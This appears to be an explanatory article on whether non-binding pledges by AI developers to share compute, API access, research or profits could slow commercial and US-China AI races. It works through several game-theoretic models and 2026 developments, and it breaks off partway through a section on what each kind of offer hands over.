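# Non-binding commitments by AI developers to share benefits and dedicate compute as a way to slow an AI arms race

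## What soft commitments are and which race they are meant to slow

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the governments of the United States and China are competing over the same technology. Many researchers, and more recently the heads of some of these companies, fear that the competition leaves too little time to make the systems safe. One proposal is for a developer to promise its rivals a share of what it stands to gain: some of its computing power, guaranteed use of its models, joint research, or money. The hope is that a rival that expects a share even if it finishes second will have less reason to hurry. In the simplest version, the promise is not binding, and the rival has to decide whether to believe it.

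Racing means developing AI faster, or with less care, than one would without competition from rivals. A company is racing if it drops a month of safety testing because a competitor is about to launch, but not if it moves quickly because its engineers have found a shortcut. Racing is hard to measure because outsiders can see roughly how fast a company moves, but nobody can observe how fast it would have moved without rivals.

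### Soft and hard promises

A soft commitment is a stated promise that no court, treaty or technical device enforces. For example, a man might promise to lend his neighbour his car whenever hers breaks down. If he later refuses, she can think less of him and tell other people, but she cannot make him hand over the keys. A hard commitment is one that the law, a third party or some technology enforces, by preventing or penalising a breach. The man's commitment would be hard if he had signed a lease on the car, because she could sue him, or if he had left a spare key with a friend who had instructions to give it to her, because she could take the car even if he changed his mind.

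Soft promises still carry some weight, because whoever breaks one has to go on dealing with the people it was made to, but outsiders often cannot see whether an AI company has kept its word. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that technology companies had widely adopted non-binding ethics principles, and that outsiders were badly placed to judge whether the companies' conduct matched them. They wanted developers to be able to answer, among other questions, whether their competitors would follow good practice or cut corners to get ahead. A rival that is promised shared benefits faces a similar problem, which is harder in one respect because the rival has to judge what the promiser will do years from now, perhaps after the promiser has won the race.

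Benefit sharing means giving others access to the resources, systems or money that advanced AI yields. The resource that comes up most is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run their models. According to *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. About $2.4 billion of that, or 27 per cent, paid for the model use that brings in revenue, and the other $6.5 billion or so went on training, research, free users and other purposes. A rival has reason to care which of these uses a developer cuts to meet a pledge of compute, because taking chips away from training slows the developer down, while taking them away from paying customers costs it money but may not slow it.

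Four pledges recur throughout the discussion:

- Dedicated compute is a stated amount or share of a developer's compute that it sets aside for a named purpose or recipient, for instance two per cent of its chips for safety researchers at a foreign university.
- Reserved API capacity is a guaranteed volume of model use, which the developer serves over its own interface (the API, or application programming interface, through which other people's software sends requests to a model) and counts in tokens, a token being a short word or part of one.
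- In a research collaboration, the developer's staff and outsiders work on an agreed problem together and both sides get the results.
- A share of the gains is a promise of money or something like it, and one form is the windfall clause, by which a company undertakes to give away a rising share of its profits if they become extraordinarily large.

A developer could make any of the four commitments soft or hard. For example, it could promise the two per cent of chips in a blog post or in a contract with the university.

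### Two races

The word "race" covers two contests, and a pledge that calms one of them might do nothing for the other.

The companies compete for customers, staff and investors, and to be first. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, listed the prizes as AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), RSI (recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance), talent, the best models, and the top test scores. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. They distinguished this commercial view from a national one, in which countries have a growing security interest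 in the most capable systems.

A company that comes second loses revenue but may catch up with its next model, whereas a government that comes second may worry that its rival will turn a lead in AI into a permanent military advantage. The same offer seems unlikely to reassure both. A share of the leader's profits would directly address a lagging company's lost revenue, but a defence ministry would want to know what the leader intends to do with its systems.

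The gaps between competitors also differ. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay of 30 November 2026 that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). These are one competitor's estimates. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over another American company, but only about a tenth to a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months over a Chinese one.

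A company might aim a pledge at rival companies because they are closest behind and most likely to overtake it. It might equally aim one at a foreign state, since private companies in the United States own most of what a state that had fallen behind would want a share of. Company leaders also cite the contest between states to explain why they will not stop, and even a pledge that satisfied every domestic rival would not answer that argument. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, Amodei argued that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

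A company's own government can obstruct its promises to a foreign state, a difficulty it does not have with promises to its neighbours. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Washington restricts China's access to advanced technology and high-end chips but permits some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors, under licence. An American developer that offered compute to a Chinese laboratory would probably need the consent of officials who are trying to stay ahead of China.

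### Where the question was posed

Barnett and Scher (2025) raised the questions of what such pledges would cost and whether they could slow a race between nations in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda published in May 2025. It came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. The agenda contains about 400 research questions, grouped mainly under four scenarios. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries jointly build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them. In the "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and to gain control over its development worldwide. In "Light-Touch", which is close to the present arrangement, private companies lead development under little regulation. In "Threat of Sabotage", development stays slow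 because countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects.

In section 3.3, on how to make a US National Project less dangerous, Barnett and Scher ask what could reduce racing between nations. They distinguish verification, in which each side checks on the other, from steps a country could take alone and from mechanisms that rest on trust. Their examples of trust-based mechanisms are scientific collaboration on safety, demonstrations of misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend), sharing safety and security research, and soft commitments to share benefits. They specify soft commitments because "hard commitments are likely technically infeasible". They give no argument for this, and "technically" leaves it unclear whether they think a treaty or contract could make such commitments binding even if technology could not.

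They then ask what different soft commitments, such as dedicated compute, dedicated API tokens and research collaborations, would cost an AI developer. Two related questions are what might be learned from the history of confidence-building measures between states, and whether a developer could build its models in a way that signals peaceful intent, for example by writing non-aggression into the document that specifies how they should behave.

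There is a slight mismatch in the passage, because the race is between nations but the promise comes from "an AI developer". This causes no trouble in the scenario it describes, where the developer is the national project, whether the government has nationalised the companies, built its own laboratory or partnered with private firms. A private company in 2026 controls its chips and its prices but cannot make promises for the American government, so findings about one kind of developer need some care when applied to the other. Barnett and Scher discuss the race between companies separately, under Light-Touch, where they ask what modest government interventions could coordinate domestic AI projects.

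The agenda also mentions benefit sharing in three other places. It presents commitments to share benefits as one possible part of an answer to how the United States and China avoid war. It lists a "credible guarantee" of benefit sharing among several non-violent ways a country might turn its lead in AI into a lasting advantage. It also names benefit sharing as something that might help countries move from threats of sabotage to an agreement with verification. Two of these three passages call for credibility, which a soft promise has difficulty providing.

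Barnett and Scher favour the Off Switch and an eventual international halt, and they advise against a US National Project. They rate the project as carrying a high risk of losing control of AI, of war and of a lasting bad political order, and a halt as carrying a low risk of the first two and a medium risk of the third. They object to racing mainly because finding and solving safety problems is slow work, so a hurried project will solve only the easiest ones. They treat soft pledges as a way to make a bad plan somewhat less bad. Readers who think a halt is out of reach will have more use for such pledges than Barnett and Scher do, but the agenda lists questions to research and gives no evidence that the pledges work.

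### The race at the end of 2026

By the second half of 2026, some of the companies were talking openly about slowing down. In August, Siegler compared the mood to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers must slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake, though he added that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. The companies then took steps mostly on their own, apart from the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026.

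Anthropic's commitment is the most specific. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, for its next system by at least six weeks. Amodei, its CEO, said the delay was to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei still called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He wants a federal law instead, and according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he thinks voluntary measures by individual companies are not enough. The article also reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale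 research continues during the delay, which makes up for part of the lost time.

The delay also shows how little outsiders can verify about a soft commitment. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, nobody outside will see the day training begins, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The post also notes that the document Anthropic filed in October, before selling shares to the public, lists the delay among the risks to investors. Because a false statement there carries legal risk, the post accepts that the company did move something. The law thus gives outsiders some reason to believe what Anthropic has said about the past, but no assurance about what it will do in January.

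It is hard to tell how much the delay slows anything. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported, and credited much of the gain to help from AI itself. Anthropic is also accused of setting the pace it complains of. Its stated strategy is a "race to the top", in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and the rest of the industry follows. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that the company has to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to do this, and that others then race as well. A rival judging a pledge from Anthropic would also see how fast the company is moving.

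In the OpenAI statement, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people, while calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Both companies were offering some form of restraint, which is different from offering to share benefits with a rival.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the agreement in September, and by 11 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that the dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he described a direct channel for either side to warn the other of serious AI incidents and expected the two to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Bessent also said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had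 agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That agreement is about as soft as a commitment between states can be, since, according to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains it.

Trump and Xi have taken opposite public positions on sharing AI and regulating it. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and rejected any global regulation that would "control or stifle" it. Xi has offered to help developing countries build AI capabilities and has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). These are promises of benefit sharing from a state in the race, but Xi addressed them to third countries, and Washington can learn little from them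 about what it could expect if China came first. Open-source models are a partial exception, since American companies can download them too.

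## Whether sharing the gains weakens the incentive to race

A promise to share slows a rival only if it reduces what the rival gains by speeding up. Making the rival richer is not enough. Suppose a developer and its rival are competing for a prize worth 100, and the rival can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent by speeding up. If the winner keeps everything, speeding up raises the rival's expected winnings from 50 to 70, a gain of 20.

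Now suppose one developer promises that, if it wins, it will give its rival 30 per cent of the prize. A rival that fully believes this expects 65 at normal speed (an even chance of 100 or 30) and 79 at the higher speed, so its gain from hurrying falls to 14. If the rival thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the developer will pay, the promised 30 is worth 6, and the gain falls only to 18.8. If both developers make the promise and each believes the other, the winner keeps 70, the loser gets 30, and the gain falls to 8.

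| Promise | Rival's return if it wins | Rival's return if it loses | Gain from speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Other side promises 30 per cent; rival believes it | 100 | 30 | 14 |
| Other side promises 30 per cent; rival gives it a 20 per cent chance | 100 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Both sides promise 30 per cent and believe each other | 70 | 30 | 8 |

In every row, the gain is the improvement in the rival's chances (20 points) multiplied by the difference between winning and losing. If the rival received a gift of 30 no matter who won, that difference would stay at 100, and the rival would have as much reason to hurry as before. A developer that intends to keep its own promise stands to win only 70, so its gain from speeding up falls from 20 to 14 even if its rival does not believe the promise. A rival that has made the same promise but privately plans to break it still expects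 to keep the full 100 if it wins, and its gain is 14 rather than 8.

Whether this changes the rival's behavior depends on the downsides of speeding up. If the extra chips, staff and risk of accidents add up to 10, the rival speeds up when the gain is 14 and holds back when it is 8. If they add up to 16, the one-sided promise is enough to hold the rival back, but only if the rival believes the promise.

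The example leaves out the other side's response and the possibility that haste ends in disaster for both sides. Economists and political scientists have built models that include these factors. Apart from one historical case, these models are the only evidence on whether sharing slows a race, and most of their numbers are assumptions.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early model of an AI race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model and adds a promise to share the gains. In the original model, each team has a capability, which is how fast it could build a transformative system if it took no precautions. Each team also chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its system avoids disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its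 capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, but if its system causes a disaster, every team gets nothing.

The incentive to race depends most on how much a team minds losing, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0.5 regards another team's victory as half as bad as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards it as equally bad, which is the case when the winner takes everything.

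Suppose the leading team is 0.2 ahead of the second, both know it, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose full safety, the second team could overtake it with a safety level of just under 0.8. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.8 to the second team, while losing to a fully safe leader would be worth only 0.5, so the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.4 to stay ahead. The second team would then have to drop to 0.2 to win, which is worth no more to it than losing to a leader with a 0.4 chance of avoiding disaster. In general, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, the race ends in disaster 60 per cent of the time, although every team would rather lose than see a disaster.

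Enmity measures how much better it is for a team to win than to lose, so the earlier promises fit into the formula. With a lead of 0.2 and a winner who takes everything, safety is 0.20. If the leader promises the second team 30 per cent of the gains and the second team believes it, safety rises to 0.29. If the second team sees only a 20 per cent chance that the leader will keep the promise, safety rises only to 0.21. If both teams make the promise and believe each other, safety reaches 0.35.

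Bova and colleagues studied a simplified windfall clause, in which the winner gives a fixed share of the prize to good causes instead of to the losers. The original proposal used a graduated payment schedule. The pledge reduces rivalry because it leaves less of the prize to fight over, provided that the teams place some value on the causes. In an example with the same two teams, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, each team values a donation at 60 per cent of what it would value keeping the money. If both pledge half the prize, the winner's safety rises from 0.40 to 0.64. If they pledge 71 per cent, it reaches 1. The winner is still better off after giving away most of the prize, with an expected value of 0.71 instead of 0.40, because without the pledge it would probably have caused a disaster and won nothing.

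Firms gain more from the clause, and so are more willing to sign it, when the race is more dangerous. More competitors, smaller differences in capability and greater enmity all make it more dangerous. In the central case, two firms do not yet know who is ahead, and both are better off pledging the entire windfall if they value donated money at least 60 per cent as much as money they keep. A firm so far ahead that it can already be fully safe without losing the race gains nothing from the clause and may be worse off with it.

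Two assumptions matter a great deal for a non-binding commitment. The clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed, so the results do not cover a developer that makes the promise alone. Bova and colleagues also assume that the winner pays. They call the clause credible because firms that learn their positions halfway through the race would rarely want to abandon the clause, but that argument applies only before somebody wins. After a safe victory, the winner has already benefited from the clause and, in the model, gains nothing more by paying. They recognise this as the largest worry about credibility and say that firms have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit, but they do not model how firms would do so.

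### Sharing knowledge with a laggard that stands down

A promise might be easier to keep if the recipient could retaliate. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models two states that accumulate AI knowledge over many rounds. In each round, a state can pay to do research, which may produce a useful discovery and may cause an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery might yield transformative AI, which brings a lasting benefit to the state that gets it first and lasting harm to the other.

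In the agreement they examined, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one of its older discoveries, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both go back to racing permanently. No court or treaty enforces it, so it is soft in the sense used here. The leader keeps sharing because the laggard could start racing again, and the laggard holds back because it receives a growing stock of tested knowledge without doing the research itself. But the laggard gives up the largest prize, since the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first and does not share that last step.

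Whether the two sides reach an agreement may depend on how far ahead the leader is. In one of Stafford and Trager's worked cases, both sides cooperate when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard refuses to stand down because it has a good chance of winning, and at three or more, the leader refuses to share because it has little to fear. In other cases a large gap is enough to stop the race, either because the laggard gives up without being offered a share or because the leader fears the laggard's accidents enough to share its gains to prevent them. If everyday AI advances are valuable enough compared with the risks, no gap allows a deal.

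Surprisingly, a larger penalty for losing the race can help cooperation. When Stafford and Trager reduced that penalty from 4 to 1 in the same worked case, the laggard became willing to cooperate at any gap, but the leader became unwilling at every gap because it no longer had much reason to make concessions to remove the threat. Stafford and Trager measure the gap in discoveries and give no way to convert it into months, so we can't tell from their model whether the leads that Amodei estimates over American or Chinese rivals are too small, too large or about right for cooperation.

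Paying a laggard not to race can work less well than sharing knowledge with it. If the leader pays a lump sum, the laggard can take it and carry on racing. If the leader pays in instalments, its lead keeps growing because only the leader is doing research. Eventually the lead is so large that the laggard would not race even if the payments stopped, so the leader stops them. The laggard can foresee this and would resume racing just before that point. The leader can foresee that too and would stop paying earlier still, and the same reasoning repeats until the deal collapses before it starts. Sharing knowledge prevents this by keeping the laggard close enough to be a threat. Stafford and Trager found that cash can still work under some conditions, for instance when discoveries come slowly, and that in a few cases it works where sharing knowledge does not. They also mention that a leader might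 let the laggard use its technology through an API without revealing how it works, but they do not analyse this. Reserved API capacity would not add to the laggard's own knowledge, so it may have the same weakness as cash.

The agreement can hold even when one side cannot see everything the other does. In one version of Stafford and Trager's model, the leader cannot observe whether the laggard is secretly doing research. The agreement still holds under some conditions, such as when transformative AI is many rounds away or accidents are likely and damaging. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over one piece of knowledge at fixed intervals. This can also work, but a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing new to share, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating.

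### Why shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a race will not slow down by itself, even if haste could kill everyone, so long as the catastrophe would harm the loser as much as the winner. In this model, two states each decide whether to be the first to deploy a very capable system. The first to deploy pays the cost of deployment. If the system turns out to be safe, that state receives most of its value and the other receives a share, which may be zero. If the system is unsafe, both suffer the same loss. The catastrophe therefore cancels out when a state compares going first with going second.

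Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each state 100. If the loser gets nothing, a state prefers going first to going second as soon as the system is worth 12.5, because 80 per cent of 12.5 covers the cost. Yet deploying has a positive expected value for that state only if the system is worth more than 37.5. At any value in between, a state deploys a system that it expects to leave it worse off than having no such system at all, because it expects the other state to deploy if it does not. Tan calls this range the suicide region. Doubling the cost of the catastrophe leaves the lower boundary at 12.5 and moves the upper one to 62.5, so a greater danger widens the region and does not slow the race. (The formula printed for this result has its sign reversed, but the claim in words is correct.)

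Sharing the prize moves the lower boundary because it makes going second more attractive relative to going first. If C is the expected loss from catastrophe (here 20 per cent of 100, or 20) and I is the cost of deployment, the region closes when the loser's share reaches C / (I + 2C). With the numbers above, that is 20 / 50, or 40 per cent. Neither state then wants to deploy until the system is worth 62.5, the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two states combined. The required share approaches half as the possible catastrophe grows.

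Tan assumes the share is certain to be delivered and describes it as the product of a treaty, which makes it a hard commitment. A soft commitment would have much less effect. If each state sees a 20 per cent chance that either side will keep its promise to share 40 per cent, the expected share is 8 per cent, and the lower boundary rises only from 12.5 to about 15. Tan concludes that voluntary coordination is insufficient and proposes combining prize-sharing with liability, by requiring developers to post capital that they forfeit if they deploy without independent safety certification.

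Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, found that shared risk can deter racing. In their model, two firms earn profits continuously and can change speed or stop at any moment. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm's system gets ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate, and it would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, racing and mutual restraint are both stable, meaning that neither firm gains by being the only one to change course. When the risk is high, perpetual racing is no longer stable.

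The two models give opposite answers because they make different assumptions about waiting. In Tan's model, a state that holds back has no effect on the danger, because the other state will deploy an equally risky system. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm that pauses keeps earning money, sees what its rival does and can start again if it has to. Tan's model seems closer to the last days before a decisive deployment, and Fudenberg and Koh's to the years before it. In the intermediate range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a non-binding promise might help even if it barely changed the firms' payoffs, because each firm would already be willing to hold back if it expected the other to do so. This is a conjecture, because their model does not include any sharing of gains.

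### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Sharing the gains can only remove the part of the race that comes from competing for them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how large that part is, using a model in which three companies each choose what share of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that reaches the end point earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of the three wipes out what all of them have.

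The companies go too fast because they want the prize and because each counts only its own third of the danger its speed creates. Gan removed each reason separately and compared the results with a common rule, a single research share that binds all three companies and maximises their joint value.

| Arrangement | Share of compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
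|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Early arrival no longer improves the odds of the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One company alone slows to 0.06% | 35% for the other two | Differs by company | 57% |

Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91 per cent of the gap. If each company already counted all the danger from its own research, removing the contest would close only 39 per cent. The order matters because the two causes of the gap, the contest and the danger that companies don't count, multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the danger behaves as if every private benefit of speed were three times as large. On average over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 per cent of the gap.

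Gan did not model a pledge to share, but did examine a smaller prize, which gives a rough idea of what sharing might do. In the main case, the prize the three companies compete for makes up half of everything they have at stake. When it makes up a quarter, they cut their research from 50 to 8 per cent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 per cent. If each company promised 30 per cent of the prize to the other two, the winner would keep 70 per cent and each loser would get 15, so they would be competing for the difference of 55 per cent. That is 27.5 per cent of the total stakes, close to the quarter that Gan examined. If the companies thought the promises had a 20 per cent chance of being kept, they would be competing for 45.5 per cent of the total stakes, not much less than the original half.

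That rough calculation holds only if all three companies promise to share. If only one did, its pledge would apply only when it won, and its two rivals would still compete with each other for a prize that neither had agreed to share. Slowing down alone also has a limited effect. When one of the three slows to the level of the common rule, the others slow from 50 to 35 per cent, and the reduction in risk is 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Gan argues that a voluntary pledge by all three to keep to the common level would not last, since each would gain by speeding up again. The White House Accord of September 2026 does not slow the race in this model, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

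One form of sharing works as well as the common rule. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each company's research would advance the same frontier. Gan shows that companies would then slow to the coordinated pace without anyone making them. In practice, companies publish late, keep some work private and cannot keep what they publish from foreign rivals, and each of these restores some of the incentive to race.

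These percentages depend on the inputs. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose figures are judgments. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on research, then chose the reward for arriving early that would make them do so. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65 to 44 per cent. Below about 12 per cent, impatience and the danger to others that companies don't count are enough to push them past the assumed speed without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, although those estimates do not assume a full-speed race. Someone who believes the lower figures should expect less from sharing the prize than these results suggest.

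### What a pledger should make of the disagreements

The models also differ on whether a larger lead is safer. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's, a larger lead is always at least as safe, because the leader can be more cautious without being overtaken. In Stafford and Trager's, a larger lead may end cooperation. The first model has a single round and the loser's research does no harm, whereas in the second the loser keeps experimenting for years and its accidents also hurt the leader. A developer with a large lead that is deciding whether to share therefore has to consider whether a distant rival's research could itself cause harm, or whether the rival is dangerous only as a competitor.

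They also disagree about openness. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams often take more risk when they know one another's capabilities, since each then knows how much safety it must give up to win. Stafford and Trager reply that this result depends on everyone knowing where the finish line is, which no AI developer currently does. When the finish line is unknown, seeing what a rival is doing lets each side punish a breach, which makes promises easier to keep. Fudenberg and Koh likewise found restraint harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. Tan expects both effects in sequence. Reliable monitoring calms the race while neither side is close to finishing, then sets off a sprint when the laggard sees that the leader is about to finish. The suggested remedy is to pair monitoring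 with a share of the prize, so that the laggard has a reason to wait.

None of these models includes a rival that is unsure whether a non-binding promise to share is sincere. Bova and colleagues and Tan assume that the winner pays, and in Stafford and Trager's agreement the threat of a renewed race keeps the leader to its promise. How a developer might make its promise believable is a separate problem, but the discounted figures given here suggest that much depends on it. At a 20 per cent chance of payment, most of the effect of sharing disappears in every model where the calculation is possible.

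### Objections to sharing

One objection is that sharing helps the laggard go faster, which could be dangerous. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula, if the leader's gifts halve its lead from 0.2 to 0.1 and enmity stays at 0.5, the winner's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The gifts would also have to halve enmity to keep safety at 0.4. The objection applies to compute, model access and know-how that the laggard receives during the race. It applies much less to a share of the winnings, which arrives after the race.

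Stafford and Trager answer the objection by having the leader share only older discoveries, as fast as it makes new ones, so that the gap never narrows. The laggard also has to stop its own research, which a gift without conditions would not require. Their historical case, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, gives this approach mixed support. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and received civilian nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could develop them. But some of the studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that states which received civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons and eventually to acquire them. One of these studies also found that signing the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. This evidence suggests that help is safer when the recipient has to promise something in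 return.

A faster follower is also not always a danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends only on how far the most capable system is ahead of the safety threshold, so a follower that catches up without passing the leader adds no risk. In the restrained outcome they describe, the follower races while the leader waits. This is less reassuring if second-rank systems are dangerous too, as they are for Stafford and Trager.

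Sharing may also attract new competitors. Suppose an outsider could enter the race at a cost of 20, with a 10 per cent chance of winning the prize of 100. It expects to win only 10, so it stays out. If the likely winner has promised 30 per cent to whoever loses, and the outsider would qualify, it can expect 37 and has good reason to enter. More competitors would make matters worse on most of the assumptions here. In Gan's main results, two companies spend 11 per cent of their compute on research, three spend 50 per cent and four spend 95 per cent, while the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 per cent. If each extra company instead brings its own separate danger, companies may research less as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

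A developer could avoid attracting newcomers by naming the recipients in advance, or by paying only those who have agreed to stand down. Either way, a competitor who is left out has the same reason to race as before. Donating to good causes avoids part of the difficulty, because an outsider gets the same benefit from the donation whether or not it enters. This favors the design that Bova and colleagues studied, though donations appeal less to rivals that care little about the causes. None of these models includes a newcomer's decision about whether to enter, so they can't be used to estimate how many newcomers a given promise would attract.

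The hardest objection to answer concerns military power. Tan assumes that the first state to build a very capable system would dominate the second in every domain, and a share of the revenue would not undo that. If losing also reduced the rival's security by 200 in the two-party example, the difference between winning and losing would be 300, and speeding up would be worth 60. A fully believed promise of 30 would lower that value by a tenth, to 54, whereas the same promise lowered it by nearly a third in the purely commercial race. Bova and colleagues note that the prize in their model could be economic power instead of profit, but they assume that the winner can divide it and give it away, which is harder to imagine for a military advantage than for money.

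Stafford and Trager's results partly address this. A laggard that is very unlikely to win may accept a deal that keeps it permanently second, because racing would leave it second anyway, and poorer. Fear of losing can also make a leader willing to negotiate, as it did when Stafford and Trager raised the stakes in their model. But the non-nuclear states that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty received security guarantees along with reactors, and the technology alone probably would not have persuaded all of them.

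A state or company may also race because it distrusts its rival's competence. Amodei's remark that authoritarian states must not build AI first is partly an argument of this kind, and Tan shows that such distrust can outweigh any division of the prize. Using the earlier figures, in which deployment costs 10 and a catastrophe means a loss of 100 for each side, suppose a developer thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 60. Going first then reduces its expected loss by 20, which is more than the cost of deployment, so it would want to go first even if it received exactly half the prize either way. Sharing the prize does not change that expected loss, but safety research might remove the incentive if it led the developer to believe that its rival's system would be as safe as its own. A developer that promised to share benefits and wanted to calm its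 rival in this way would have to convince the rival that its systems were safe, which requires evidence about those systems more than a share of their earnings.

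## Choosing what to offer and to whom

Different rivals stand to lose different things by coming second, so a developer has to identify whom it wants to reassure, and what that party fears losing, before deciding what to offer. A developer can easily make the mistake of choosing the offer first, because it already has a product and can announce a free version at short notice.

A company may fear for its revenue, and a state may fear military weakness. A state may also worry that a foreign supplier will one day cut off AI systems its economy depends on, and both may worry that whoever leads the race will lose control of its system and harm everyone. Money does little to ease these last two fears. Joint safety research might make an accident less likely, but it would not help a company that is losing customers.

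Identifying the parties to an offer takes some thought because states do not always distinguish a foreign company from its government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could show restraint in AI, cites evidence that Chinese military researchers consistently connected Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, with the United States. It also notes that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have received American defence awards worth up to $200 million. An American company that makes an offer to a Chinese laboratory should expect Beijing to ask what the American government wants from the offer.

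*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the fullest list of possible offers. It divides what can be shared into the resources used to build AI (compute, data, skilled staff and knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds. Dedicated compute falls in the first category, as does research collaboration, which mostly shares staff and know-how. Reserved API capacity falls in the second and a share of the gains in the third. The report analyses policy options but does not test them. It is mainly about sharing between countries, and calming a race is only one of the motives it considers, alongside growth in poorer countries, technological independence and winning allies.

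### What each offer hands over

Dedicated compute can mean the chips themselves or time on chips that stay in the developer's data centre. The recipient can use either to train a new model, adapt an existing one or run an application. A developer cannot recall chips it has shipped, but it can expand, reduce or end access to its cloud. It can also decide how much freedom cloud users get, from direct control of the hardware, which lets a skilled team build almost anything, to ready-made tools that steer users towards applications.

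The main danger of sharing compute is that the recipient trains a harmful or competing model. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider could classify the work on its machines to check that nobody is using shared chips to train a high-risk model. Controls built into future chips might do the same after the chips are delivered, but Dennis and colleagues say these controls need substantial further research.

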